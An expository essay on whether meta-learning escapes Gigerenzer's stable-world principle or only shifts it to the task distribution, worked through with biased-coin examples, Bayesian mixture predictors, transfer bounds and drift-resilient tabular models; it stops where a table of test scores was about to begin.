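# Does meta-learning escape the stable-world assumption, or only move it to the task distribution?

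## The stable-world principle and learning to learn

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a family of machine-learning methods for training one system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from very little data. An ordinary forecasting system is fitted to one process and tends to go wrong when that process changes. A meta-learned system is trained on tasks that differ from one another, so it may not need a stable world at all. It may also need stability just as much, but in the distribution of tasks, where the need is harder to see.

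The best-known statement of that need comes from outside machine learning. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people decide with little time and information, set out the stable-world principle in his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022).

### What the principle claims

The stable-world principle, as Gigerenzer (2023) states it in *Psychological AI*, is that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, however much data there is. He usually illustrates this by contrasting chess and Go with predicting a virus. In The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, he grants that deep neural networks beat people at both games, but advises anyone who wants to predict a coronavirus to "keep your hands off complex algorithms".

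Google Flu Trends is a real case of the virus example. It estimated the number of flu-related doctor visits from Google searches. Its engineers trained it on data from 2003 to 2007, when flu rose in winter and fell in summer. When swine flu struck in the spring of 2009, the system's estimates were too low for months. This can't happen in chess, because a bishop moves the same way today as it did in every game of the training data.

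"Well-defined" and "stable" are separate conditions, and the flu case fails mainly on stability, because a weekly count of doctor visits is a clear enough target. "Well-defined" is also looser than it sounds. Gigerenzer counts the quiz show *Jeopardy!* among the well-defined games, and the notes to an episode of El Podcast with him as guest list translation beside chess among the tasks where AI works. Neither quiz questions nor translation come with rules from which anyone could compute the right answer. Stability is the condition that matters for meta-learning. In an interview about the book, Gigerenzer described stable situations as ones where tomorrow will probably be the same as today.

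Read literally, the stable-world principle would rule out far too much. Flu varies between January and July, but this regular change did not harm Google Flu Trends because the training data contained it. The harm came when the pattern of change itself changed. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, gives a better version of the principle, requiring an environment that does not evolve *unexpectedly*. Whether a change is unexpected depends on what the system's training covered, and much of the dispute over meta-learning depends on that.

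The claim is also best taken as a comparison between complex models and simple rules that ignore most of the data. A complex model may still be of some use in an unstable situation, but Gigerenzer argues that it loses its advantage over simple rules there. He supports this with forecasting contests between the two.

### Risk and uncertainty

Gigerenzer derives the stable-world principle from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between measurable uncertainty, which he called risk, and uncertainty that cannot be measured. Knight argued that the two were too different to share a name. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) build on this distinction in *Heuristics*. Under risk, a person knows all the options and their consequences and can reliably estimate the probabilities, and the standard example is a lottery. Under uncertainty, some of the options, consequences or probabilities cannot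 be known or reliably estimated.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage introduced the term *small world* for a situation in which one can list all the future states and their consequences. If the probabilities are also known, it is a situation of risk. If they are not, decision theorists call it ambiguity. In a *large world*, nobody can complete the lists, perhaps because they keep changing in ways no one foresaw. Savage thought that even planning a picnic was too large a world for his theory. Gigerenzer holds that no probability distribution over the states of a large world is meaningful, not even a subjective one.

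Chess fits awkwardly into this scheme because Savage excluded it too. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) separates the two reasons for exclusion. Chess is intractable because neither people nor computers can calculate the best move, even though the rules fix every possible position. The picnic is uncertain because something may happen that nobody had listed as a possibility. Machines came to dominate chess without computing the optimal game, so the stable-world principle cannot be a claim about how hard a calculation is. Faster computers help with intractability, but they do not, by themselves, identify the possibilities nobody listed.

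Meta-learning theory starts by assigning probabilities to a collection of possible tasks. Gigerenzer would call this a small world, however large the collection is.

### Stationary data and independent data

Statisticians have a stricter notion that covers part of what Gigerenzer means by "stable". A process is *stationary* if its statistical behaviour does not depend on when one observes it. For example, any pattern of five successive observations is as likely to occur starting today as starting in ten years.

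People often confuse stationarity with a stronger condition, that data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every observation comes from the same distribution and carries no information about the others. Stationary data need not be independent. Suppose that in some town each day has a 0.8 probability of being wet or dry like the day before, and that this has been true for centuries. The weather there is stationary but not independent, since rain today makes rain tomorrow much more likely. Data can also be independent without being stationary. If a coin wears down a little with every toss, each toss may still be independent of the others while the odds slowly drift.

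Machine-learning practice relies on the i.i.d. condition more than it may appear to. The standard test trains a model on part of the data and measures its error on the rest. Gigerenzer calls this out-of-sample prediction and objects that drawing repeatedly from one population creates a small world by construction. He considers real forecasting "out-of-population", meaning that the new cases come from a different population than the old ones.

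### A mint full of coins

Suppose a mint makes biased coins, and every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One coin might land heads 9 times in 10 and the next 3 times in 10. A neural network sees a short run of tosses from one coin and, after each toss, estimates the probability that the next will be heads. It then does the same for thousands of other coins.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use this very set-up, with runs of 100 tosses. Their description of the training loop has four steps:

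1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Draw a coin from the mint.
3. Toss it to produce a sequence.
4. Adjust the network's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) slightly, so as to reduce its prediction error on that sequence.

The error measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The network is never given the coin's bias, and memorising one coin's bias would not help because the next sequence comes from a different coin. The way to lower the average error over thousands of coins is to learn a good procedure for estimating the bias of *any* coin from this mint after seeing its first few tosses.

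Mathematicians have long known that the best procedure for this mint is Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of heads so far and divides by the number of tosses plus two. The rule gives a probability of heads of 1/2 before the first toss. After one head in one toss, it gives 2/3, whereas the raw frequency would absurdly give certainty. After eight heads in ten tosses, it gives 3/4.

A trained network comes close to this. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long, and then plotted the states of its memory. Laplace's rule needs only two running counts, heads and tails, so heads-then-tails should leave the memory in the same state as tails-then-heads. The plot closely resembled the grid that two such counters would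 produce, though nobody had programmed the network to count.

Each coin in this picture is a *task*, meaning one data-generating process to be learned. The mint's output is the *task distribution*, the probability distribution from which tasks come, also called the environment in some of the literature. Its *support* is the set of tasks that have positive probability. Where tasks vary continuously, as biases do, a task is in the support if every neighbourhood around it has positive probability. The mint just described has every bias from 0 to 1 in its support. If a mint made only coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, its support would be those two tasks, and a fair coin would lie outside it.

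A task can thus be new and still lie within the support. A coin of bias 0.3141 may never have come up in training, but the first mint could have produced it, and Genewein and colleagues do not count it as substantially novel.

Once the mint has struck a coin, its tosses are i.i.d. But they are not independent to a predictor that does not know which coin it has, because one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3. Everything the network learns about a new coin comes from this dependence. In Savage's terms, a lone coin of unknown bias is a case of ambiguity, since the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. If the coin comes from a mint with a known spread of biases, the ambiguity becomes risk, because every sequence of tosses then has a definite probability.

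### The slow learner and the fast learner

Meta-learning involves a slow learner and a fast one. The slow learner is *meta-training*, which adjusts the weights over many sequences (100,000 in Ortega and colleagues' work). It produces the fast learner, the *meta-learned adapter*, which estimates a new coin's bias within ten tosses.

The slow learner passes the fast one an *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Almost everyone continues it with 5, yet the polynomial t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 yields the same first four numbers and then 29. Both continuations fit the data, so the preference for 5 has to come from elsewhere. Engineers can build in such preferences by hand, but in meta-learning they come from the training tasks. An agent that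 trains in a single maze learns the way through that maze, whereas one that trains on many mazes of a broad class learns a general strategy for exploring a new one.

In *in-context learning*, the fast learner adapts without changing the weights. Some other meta-learning methods find a good starting point for the weights and then adjust them by a few steps on each new task. The coin network's weights, however, are frozen once meta-training ends, and all further adaptation takes place in its memory. Large language models adapt in a comparable way when a user puts a few worked examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern. Genewein and colleagues regard today's leading models as implicitly meta-trained on a rich distribution of data sources that nobody has written down. They add that limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs may all keep such models from reaching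 the theoretical ideal. Another difficulty is that nobody can list what lies in the support for a language model, as anyone can for the mint.

The *ideal Bayesian predictor* averages over all tasks in the task distribution, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it explains the data so far. For the mint with evenly spread biases, this predictor is Laplace's rule. No predictor has a lower expected log loss over the task distribution, so meta-training pushes a network towards it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The meta-trained agents behaved like the ideal ones, and the two kinds of agent shared enough internal structure that one could approximately simulate the other.

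The same approach also works when a coin's bias changes. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) generated sequences in which the bias switched abruptly at unannounced moments. On sequences of 256 tosses, a trained recurrent network matched the prediction error of the optimal algorithm for that pattern of switches, and it adjusted quickly after each one. Each task in this experiment was a whole sequence, switches included, and the test sequences came from the same distribution of switches as the training sequences. The network's success therefore does not clearly contradict Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, even though the odds could change within a sequence.

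Standard meta-training assumes that tasks are i.i.d. draws from one fixed distribution. Ortega and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and say it may be "restrictive and unrealistic". In Gigerenzer's terms, testing on a new coin from the same mint the training coins came from is an out-of-sample test, where the sample is made up of coins rather than tosses. Testing on a coin from a different mint would be an out-of-population test.

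One of two competing views is that a meta-learned adapter escapes the stable-world principle, because after a few tosses it can predict well even for a coin it has never seen or one that changes halfway through. On this view, a new task need not resemble earlier ones, since the adapter learns it from the new task's data.

The second claim, the *relocation argument*, is that the adapter has only moved the stable-world assumption from the data within each task to the supply of tasks. On this argument, future tasks must still resemble past ones, because the adapter's way of learning suits the tasks that the mint supplied during training and nothing guarantees that it will suit a coin from elsewhere.

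## The argument that meta-learning only moves the assumption

The relocation argument has four steps:

1. Meta-training minimises the average loss over tasks from some distribution.
2. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the ideal Bayesian predictor for that distribution.
3. Guarantees about performance on later tasks hold only if those tasks come from the same distribution.
4. Meta-learning therefore presupposes stability after all, in the task distribution instead of in the data of each task.

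The claim that meta-learning only moves the assumption has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that meta-learning still assumes something about the tasks it will face, so a meta-learned adapter will do badly in some worlds. The strong reading is that the remaining assumption is the original one and no weaker, so meta-learning is no better at handling an unstable world.

If the four steps are sound, they establish the weak reading, but they can't establish the strong one because none of them compares the sizes of the two assumptions. Betting that tomorrow's coin will come from the same mint as today's is still a bet, but it is much safer than betting that the coin will have the same bias.

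Step 1 just describes the training loop. Steps 2 and 3 need proof, and step 3 turns out to need some repair.

### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Write θ for a task, P(θ) for its probability under the task distribution, and P(x | θ) for the probability that this task produces the whole sequence x. A predictor q also gives every sequence a probability, q(x), which is the product of its successive predictions. Its log loss on the sequence is −log q(x). Ortega and colleagues write the quantity that meta-training minimises as an average over tasks of an average over sequences:

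Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) · [−log q(x)]

The predictor sees the tosses and never the identity of the coin, so q(x) does not vary with θ. One can therefore add up over the tasks first, which turns all of them into a single distribution over sequences, the *mixture*:

m(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ)

The average loss is now −Σ_x m(x) log q(x), and this splits into two parts:

−Σ_x m(x) log m(x) + Σ_x m(x) log [m(x) / q(x)]

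The first part is the entropy of the mixture, which does not depend on the predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from m, written D(m‖q), which is never negative and is zero only when q and m are the same. The mixture is therefore the best predictor that does not know the task, and D(m‖q) is the *excess loss* of q relative to it.

Two tosses are enough to show this. Under the mint with evenly spread biases, heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability 1/3, and the two mixed results each have 1/6. A network that always predicts 1/2 gives all four results probability 1/4. Its excess loss from ignoring the first toss when predicting the second is 2/3 · log₂(4/3) + 1/3 · log₂(2/3), or about 0.08 bits.

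The word "mixture" suggests a dull average that never learns anything, but the formula contains all the learning. Dividing the mixture's probability for a longer sequence by its probability for a shorter one gives the prediction for the next toss:

m(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past)

Here P(θ | past) is the weight of each task after a Bayesian update on the past tosses. Suppose a mint makes coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 in equal numbers. Before any toss, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5. One head raises the weight of the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.8 and the predicted probability of heads to 0.68. A second head raises the weight to 0.94 and the prediction to 0.76. However many heads follow, the prediction never passes 0.8, because the mint makes no coin with a higher bias.

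Ortega and colleagues add that if the true task is among those in the mixture, the mixture's predictions converge, with probability one, to the predictions of someone who knew the true task from the start. Log loss keeps the algebra short, but Genewein and colleagues note that the theory extends to other losses.

### What the network and its training must achieve

The derivation describes the predictor that minimises the training loss, but doesn't show that a real network reaches that minimum. Genewein and colleagues require that the network be expressive enough to represent the ideal predictor and that training fully converge on it. If both conditions hold, the network's predictions are nearly indistinguishable from those of an explicit Bayesian calculation. In their earlier work on coins that switch bias, Genewein and colleagues call this *amortised* inference, because the demanding computation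 is done in advance, during training.

Meta-training also estimates the double average from a finite number of sampled sequences rather than computing it, so Ortega and colleagues claim a close match only for the most probable sequences. How a trained network handles improbable ones has to be tested by experiment.

The literature calls a problem *realisable* in two senses, and the relocation argument is easier to judge if they are kept separate. The first is that the network can represent the ideal predictor, which a bigger network or longer training can help with. The second is that the process generating the data is one of the tasks in the mixture. No amount of computing power can make this true, because it depends on what happens in the future. Ortega and colleagues assume realisability in both senses, and the dispute over meta-learning is about the second.

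### Baxter's fixed environment

Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000) gives the standard theory behind step 3. Baxter defines an environment as the set of all possible tasks together with a probability distribution Q over them. The learner draws n tasks independently from Q, then m examples from each.

The learner uses these to pick a *hypothesis space*, a set of candidate solutions to search when the next task arrives. A small space makes later learning fast if it contains a good solution. In Baxter's handwriting example, a preprocessing stage that removes small rotations from an image helps with every character, so a learner that has discovered it on some characters can learn the others from fewer examples. The measure of success is the error of the best solution in the space for each task, averaged over tasks from Q.

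Baxter's main theorem is that, if n and m are large enough, this average error on new tasks will very probably exceed the average error on the training tasks by no more than a small margin. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 130,000 tasks, even when the family of hypothesis spaces is as simple as possible. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer tasks can be enough in practice. Baxter reports an experiment in which a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters was then used to learn 2,600 others.

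Learning from many tasks reduces the number of examples needed for each one. When the learner is looking for a good set of features, the number of examples per task scales as a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a reflects how many examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b reflects the richness of the possible feature sets. As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, and the learner needs only enough examples to learn what is specific to each task.

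The stability this presupposes is limited but strict: Q can be any distribution, and the learner needs no prior knowledge of it, but the new tasks must come from the same Q. Baxter's *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), another early paper with a late online date, openly introduces the distribution as an assumption for the sake of the analysis, not as a finding about handwriting or anything else.

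Baxter's list of possible environments includes stock price prediction as well as faces, spoken words and fingerprints. The set of fingerprint problems may well stay the same for a century, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the set of stock price problems will. Forecasting of that sort is where the stable-world principle was supposed to matter.

Even in a fixed environment, the guarantee covers only the average error across tasks. Baxter points out that performance can still be very bad on some tasks, though the guarantee limits how common they can be. If the average error is at most 0.05, then at most one task in ten, drawn from Q, can have an error of 0.5 or more. If the distribution changes so that most tasks are of this bad kind, the average error rises above 0.05 and the limit no longer holds.

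Ordinary learning theory takes m independent examples from a fixed distribution and bounds the error on the next example. Baxter's theorem closely resembles this result, but it takes n independent tasks from a fixed distribution and bounds the error on the next task. This resemblance is probably the best evidence that the argument that meta-learning only moves the assumption is at least partly right.

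Strictly speaking, Baxter's theory adds a second assumption about the task distribution rather than moving the original one, because it still requires the examples within each task to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Ortega and colleagues allow a task to be any process that generates sequences, including one that changes over time, so their version comes closer to moving the assumption.

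If a theorem assumes a fixed environment, its guarantee no longer applies when the environment changes, but that doesn't mean the adapter will fail. Finding out what happens then requires either a bound that allows for the change or a calculation of what the adapter would do.

### Bounds for a changed environment

Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, describe the shared environment as a key assumption of the standard theory and doubt that it is realistic in some applications. Their example is a health app trained on one population of users and released to another. They bound the gap between the loss during meta-training and the average loss on tasks from the new environment.

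Several terms in this bound should shrink towards zero as the number of tasks and the data per task increase, but one term does not. It depends on D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data from the old environment and the data from the new one. For a loss bounded between 0 and 1, only √(D/2) is left in the end.

A coin example shows how large a gap this bound still allows. Suppose a *narrow* mint makes coins with biases spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, and a *broad* mint makes coins with biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the training coins come from the narrow mint and the later coins from the broad mint, D is at most the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, and it approaches that value as the sequences get longer. The bound on the gap is then 0.90, and the largest possible gap is 1. If the later coins all have a bias of 0.9 instead, four tosses per coin are enough to raise the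 bound above 1, so it no longer rules out any gap.

Jose and colleagues also consider training on a mixture of tasks from both environments, which reduces the weight of D in the bound. This is a sensible remedy for the health app, whose makers can collect data from the new population, but it doesn't help with a change that nobody foresaw.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, measure the change differently. They draw the training tasks and the later tasks from two distributions that are a certain *Wasserstein distance* apart, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two coins, this is the difference in bias, and for two mints, it is the smallest average change in bias that would turn one mint's output into the other's.

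Under the theorem, the average loss changes by at most C times this distance, where C depends on how steeply the loss and the predictions can vary. For the absolute error and a predictor that reports the observed frequency of heads, C is about 2.41. If the narrow mint's range slips from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.65, the distance is 0.05 and the loss can change by at most 0.12, which is a useful bound. If the mint switches to coins of bias 0.9, the distance is 0.4 and the bound is 0.97, which is too loose to be useful.

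The Wasserstein bound has the advantage that the two mints need not have any coins in common. It has costs of its own, however:

- The loss must have limited steepness. Log loss does not qualify unless something keeps the predicted probabilities away from zero, because it rises without limit as they approach it.
- The predictions must not change too abruptly with the examples. Liu and colleagues prove that their idealised transformers satisfy this, but their constant compounds from layer to layer, so it could be very large for a deep network.
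- The term for the change in environment stays the same however many training tasks there are, and however many examples the prompt contains.

Step 3 is therefore a little too strong. Guarantees can survive a change in the task distribution, but only if someone can say in advance how large the change could be. This replaces the assumption that the environment stays the same with the assumption that it changes by no more than a known amount. That may be reasonable for the range of coins a mint produces, but it is hard to see how anyone could set such a limit in the situations Gigerenzer has in mind.

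### A coin from outside the mint

With coins, one can calculate the ideal predictor's loss exactly instead of bounding it. If the ideal predictor for the narrow mint receives a coin of bias 0.9, excess loss now means the number of extra bits it uses compared with someone who knows the coin's bias.

After each toss, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the biases that best explain the results. Among those from 0.4 to 0.6, the best explanation for a long run of mostly heads is 0.6. The prediction therefore rises from 0.5 towards 0.6 and stays there. Each further toss then costs, on average,

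0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.526 − 0.200 = 0.326 bits

more than it costs the person who knows the coin. This never improves. Over 1,000 tosses it comes to some 326 bits, and the predictor pays about 8 more on the way from 0.5 to 0.6, so the full total is about 334. Over 10,000 tosses the total is nearly 3,300.

The predictor still adapts, and it does better than it would with no adaptation. A fixed prediction of 1/2 would have a loss of 1 bit per toss. The narrow predictor's loss settles at about 0.80 bits, compared with 0.47 for a person who knows the coin. The predictor has learned everything its task distribution allows, which is that this must be one of the most head-heavy coins the narrow mint makes.

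On the same coin, Laplace's rule, the ideal predictor for the broad mint, has an expected excess loss of 4.7 bits *in total* over 1,000 tosses. The total keeps growing, but more and more slowly, so ten times as many tosses add about 1.7 bits. Most of the excess loss comes from the early tosses, when the rule has little data from which to estimate the coin's bias.

A broad prior can make predictions worse. If the coin is fair, as a coin from the narrow mint might be, Laplace's rule still assigns some probability to biases that never occur at that mint. The table shows the expected excess loss for both predictors over 1,000 tosses.

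| Biases that the predictor allows for | Fair coin | Coin of bias 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.6 bits | 334 bits |
| 0 to 1 | 3.9 bits | 4.7 bits |

The narrow predictor saves about 2.3 bits when its assumption holds and loses about 330 when the assumption fails this badly, so the broad predictor is the better choice for anyone with even a slight doubt about the mint.

The bounds for changed environments do not reflect this difference. The Wasserstein distance to a supply of 0.9 coins is 0.40 from the narrow mint and 0.41 from the broad mint. The divergence that Jose and colleagues use grows faster with the number of tosses for the broad mint than for the narrow one. By either measure, the broad mint is slightly worse preparation for the 0.9 coin, yet it leads to about one seventieth of the narrow mint's loss. The bounds are still correct, since they are only upper limits. But they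 measure how far the later tasks are from the training tasks overall, while the ideal predictor's loss depends on whether the training tasks included any close to the new one.

### Improbable tasks and excluded tasks

A short general rule lies behind these figures. Suppose that the true task has weight w in the task distribution. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w times the probability that the true task gives to the sequence. So, for every sequence x,

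m(x) ≥ w · P(x | true task)

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−log m(x) ≤ −log P(x | true task) + log(1/w)

The left side is the total loss of the ideal Bayesian predictor. The first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew the task. The excess loss is therefore at most log(1/w), and this limit is on the total over the entire sequence, however long it is. Ortega and colleagues give the rule in the form of an average per observation, which falls towards zero in proportion to one over the number of observations. (Their printed inequality lacks a minus sign on the right-hand side.)

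Because w enters only through its logarithm, even an extremely improbable task can add only a few bits of loss. A weight of one in a thousand limits the total extra loss to 10 bits, one in a million to 20, and one in a billion to 30. If the narrow mint makes a 0.9 coin once in every million, the ideal predictor that takes this into account will treat such a coin as an unusually lucky 0.6 coin for roughly the first fifty tosses. By then it has enough evidence to move its predictions to 0.9. The total extra loss is at most 20 bits, whether the coin is tossed a thousand times or a billion.

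If a coin has a weight of zero instead of one in a million, the loss no longer has a limit. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's weight by how well the task explains the data, so a weight of zero stays at zero however many heads come up. The difference between the two weights looks negligible in a description of the mint, but over 1,000 tosses it raises the loss from at most 20 bits to 334.

For continuous distributions, the rule applies to a neighbourhood of the true task, because a single exact bias such as 0.9 has weight zero even under the broad mint. The mint example defined the support by neighbourhoods for the same reason. The biases from 0.89 to 0.91 have a joint weight of 0.02, which gives log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Using a bias from that range instead of the exact one adds less than 1 bit over 1,000 tosses, so the total is below 6.6 bits, consistent with the exact figure of 4.7.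 Longer sequences require a smaller neighbourhood, which has less weight, so the total keeps growing slowly, but the total per toss still goes to zero.

For an excluded task, the lasting loss per toss depends on how closely the best available task approximates the true one. A coin of bias 0.61 lies outside the narrow mint's range, but 0.6 is so close that the predictor's extra loss settles at only about 0.3 bits per 1,000 tosses. The loss can also be infinite. If a mint makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins, its ideal predictor is certain of every later result after one toss, and an ordinary coin will sooner or later cause it an infinite log loss.

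### How much smaller the assumption becomes

The rule holds for every task with positive weight, however that task is chosen, even if an opponent picks the worst one on purpose. Suppose the mint switches overnight to making only a kind of coin that used to be one in a thousand. The task distribution has changed drastically, yet the ideal predictor for the old distribution has a total loss on each new coin at most 10 bits higher than that of someone who knew the bias, and it eventually predicts just as well.

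This is a counterexample to step 3 if that step is meant as a claim about all guarantees. Guaranteeing the lowest average loss does require the same task distribution, or one at a known distance, but a guarantee of eventually learning the task requires only that the old distribution gave it some weight. So the strong reading of "merely" is wrong, at least for an ideal predictor with long tasks. Such a predictor needs new tasks to fall within the support of the old distribution. This is a much weaker assumption than that tasks will arrive with the same frequencies as before, let alone that tomorrow's coin will have the same bias as today's.

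The weak reading holds, and the example of the 0.9 coin at the narrow mint is enough to prove it. In the assumption that remains, the support of the task distribution plays the same role as the complete list of possible states in Savage's small world. Gigerenzer could accept every calculation here and still reply that the interesting cases are those in which the list is incomplete.

How far the assumption shrinks also depends on the length of the tasks. The memory resets with every coin, so the predictor incurs the 10-bit loss again. If each coin lasts for only ten tosses, the predictor never sees the fifty or so it needs to recognize a 0.9 coin with a weight of one in a million, and it treats that coin almost exactly as though the mint could not make it. Over such short tasks, the old frequencies matter a great deal, and the strong reading is nearer the truth.

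Finally, the rule describes the ideal predictor, and meta-training barely penalizes a network for departing from it on rare tasks. A network that ignores the one-in-a-million coin loses at least 314 bits more than the ideal predictor over 1,000 tosses when that coin turns up. But this happens once in a million sequences, so the average excess loss is only about 0.0003 bits per sequence. A training run of 100,000 sequences, like the one in Ortega and colleagues' coin experiment, would most likely never include the coin, so the network would have no chance to learn about it even though the coin is in the support.

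## Stability at successive levels of change

The main objection to the claim that meta-learning *merely* moves the stable-world assumption is that a task doesn't have to be a stable process. If the world changes within each training task, an adapter can learn to deal with change, and only the way the world changes has to stay the same. Genewein and colleagues trained their networks on coins that switched bias without warning. The same training method, on a larger scale, might have coped with swine flu.

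The objection is right that the assumption gets weaker. How much weaker, and at what price, is easiest to see with coins.

### Constant, switching and restless coins

- A *constant* coin has an unknown bias that never changes.
- A *switching* coin changes its bias at unannounced moments, but the pattern of change is fixed. For example, the probability of a switch may be one in ten at every toss.
- A *restless* coin changes its pattern of change as well. It may switch about once in 1,000 tosses for a long time and then start switching about once in ten.

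A constant coin is a switching coin with zero probability of switching, and a switching coin is a restless coin whose pattern stays the same. Assuming only that a coin is restless therefore rules out fewer worlds than assuming that it is constant.

The gain can be very large. Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.9 for 500 tosses and 0.1 for the next 500. Laplace's rule, which suits coins with a constant bias, adjusts slowly after the switch because it still counts the first 500 tosses. Its excess loss, compared with someone who knows both biases and when the switch happens, is about 535 bits. Now consider a predictor that gives half its weight to "no switch" and spreads the other half evenly over the 999 possible moments for a single switch, restarting Laplace's rule after the switch. Its expected excess loss is under 20 bits, of which about 11 come from uncertainty about when the switch happens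 and the rest from learning the two biases. If the coin's bias is constant, this predictor loses at most 1 bit more than Laplace's rule.

Some adapters trained on switching coins do poorly on constant ones, though. If every training coin switched exactly every 20 tosses, it would be best to restart after each twentieth toss. On a fair coin that never changes, Laplace's rule with these restarts has an expected excess loss of about 59 bits over 1,000 tosses, compared with 3.9 without them. Whoever designs the task distribution therefore has to deliberately include tasks that don't change.

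### What a wider assumption costs in speed

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and switches between the two with some fixed probability at each toss. The table compares two ideal predictors that assume different switching rates and have both just seen a long run of heads.

| Assumed switching rate | Probability given to heads | The same after one tail | Tails in a row until a switch seems more likely than not |
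|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 4 |

The predictor that assumes frequent switches responds to a real one after a single tail. But a coin of bias 0.9 lands tails about once in ten tosses even without a switch, and each time this predictor lowers its forecast to about even. If the coin never switches, these false alarms keep adding about 0.11 bits per toss to the predictor's loss. The predictor that assumes rare switches has almost no added loss on such a coin, but responds to a real switch more slowly. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) describes a similar dilemma in practice, where static models ignore change over time and adaptive ones give up long-term stability for immediate adjustment.

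A predictor must also learn how often a restless coin switches. Suppose the coin has gone 1,000 tosses without a switch and now begins to switch once in ten tosses. A predictor that assumes each coin keeps one of the two rates for good has by then collected about 110 bits of evidence against the higher rate. Each new switch offsets at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so the predictor needs at least 17 switches before it favours the higher rate. If it had allowed a chance of one in 10,000 per toss that the rate changes, it would have had only about 13 bits to overcome, and two or three switches might have been enough. If the rate never changes, that allowance adds less than 0.2 bits to the predictor's total log loss over 1,000 tosses.

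Even so, a predictor that starts with the correct rate of one in ten responds at the first tail, without waiting for two or three switches. Widening the assumption always makes responses somewhat slower in the worlds that the narrower assumption already covered. The slowdown is small if those worlds keep a reasonable share of the weight.

### Networks that learned a pattern of switches

Genewein and colleagues tested whether real networks reach this ideal. They compared five types of network: two kinds of recurrent network, each with and without an extra store for past information, and a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They trained each type from ten random starting points on several patterns of switches, then scored it on 10,000 new sequences of 256 tosses.

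Two of the patterns have a known ideal algorithm. In one, called *halving* here, a fair coin flip decides whether the bias changes at the midpoint of the sequence, further flips decide the same for each half, and so on. This gives an average of four switches per sequence. In the *fading* pattern, a switch becomes less likely the longer the current bias has lasted.

When training and test sequences followed the same pattern, the best network of each type came close to the ideal algorithm, though the plain recurrent network did slightly worse on the halving pattern. On the fading pattern, every network from every starting point matched the ideal algorithm almost exactly. When switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned the interval and predicted the switches perfectly.

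The researchers then tested networks trained on the halving or fading pattern on sequences in which the length of each stretch was drawn evenly from 1 to 256 tosses. Neither the networks nor the exact algorithms for the two training patterns were optimal on these sequences. Networks trained on the fading pattern did about as well as the algorithm for that pattern, while networks trained on the evenly drawn lengths beat it. So the shortfall came from the assumption about when switches happen, and better training on the old pattern wouldn't have removed it. Such training might even have increased the shortfall, since the networks that had matched the halving algorithm most closely seemed to be the least robust.

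A recurrent network still showed the inherited assumption when it was tested on 512 tosses from a coin that never switched. It had learned the halving pattern on 256-toss sequences. Most of its extra loss came around toss 128, which was the midpoint of a training sequence and so the most likely point for a switch in training, and around toss 384.

These sequences contain only heads and tails, and the networks had practically unlimited training data from a known pattern. Real data offers neither advantage.

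### Tables from a changing causal model

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables, much as the coin networks do from coin flips. Its input is a whole table of labelled rows, such as patients with known outcomes, and it predicts the labels of further rows without changing its weights. Its developers trained it on millions of synthetic tables. Each table comes from a randomly drawn *structural causal model*, a network of variables in which each depends on its causes and some random noise.

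The ordinary TabPFN assumes that one causal model generates the entire table. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption by adding a second causal model that changes the first. Given a point in time, the second model calculates how much to shift the strength of certain causal links. Only a few links shift in each table, but the shifts can be correlated and non-linear. By training on about 30.7 million such tables, the transformer could learn to estimate a trend from the earlier rows and extend it to later ones.

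In the terms used for coins, these are switching worlds with an unknown pattern. The pattern differs between tables, but a single second model governs each table throughout. A restless world would need a third model that changes the second.

For the test, Helli and colleagues used 18 datasets, eight artificial and ten real. The models saw labelled rows from earlier periods and predicted labels in later ones. The scores for accuracy were as follows:

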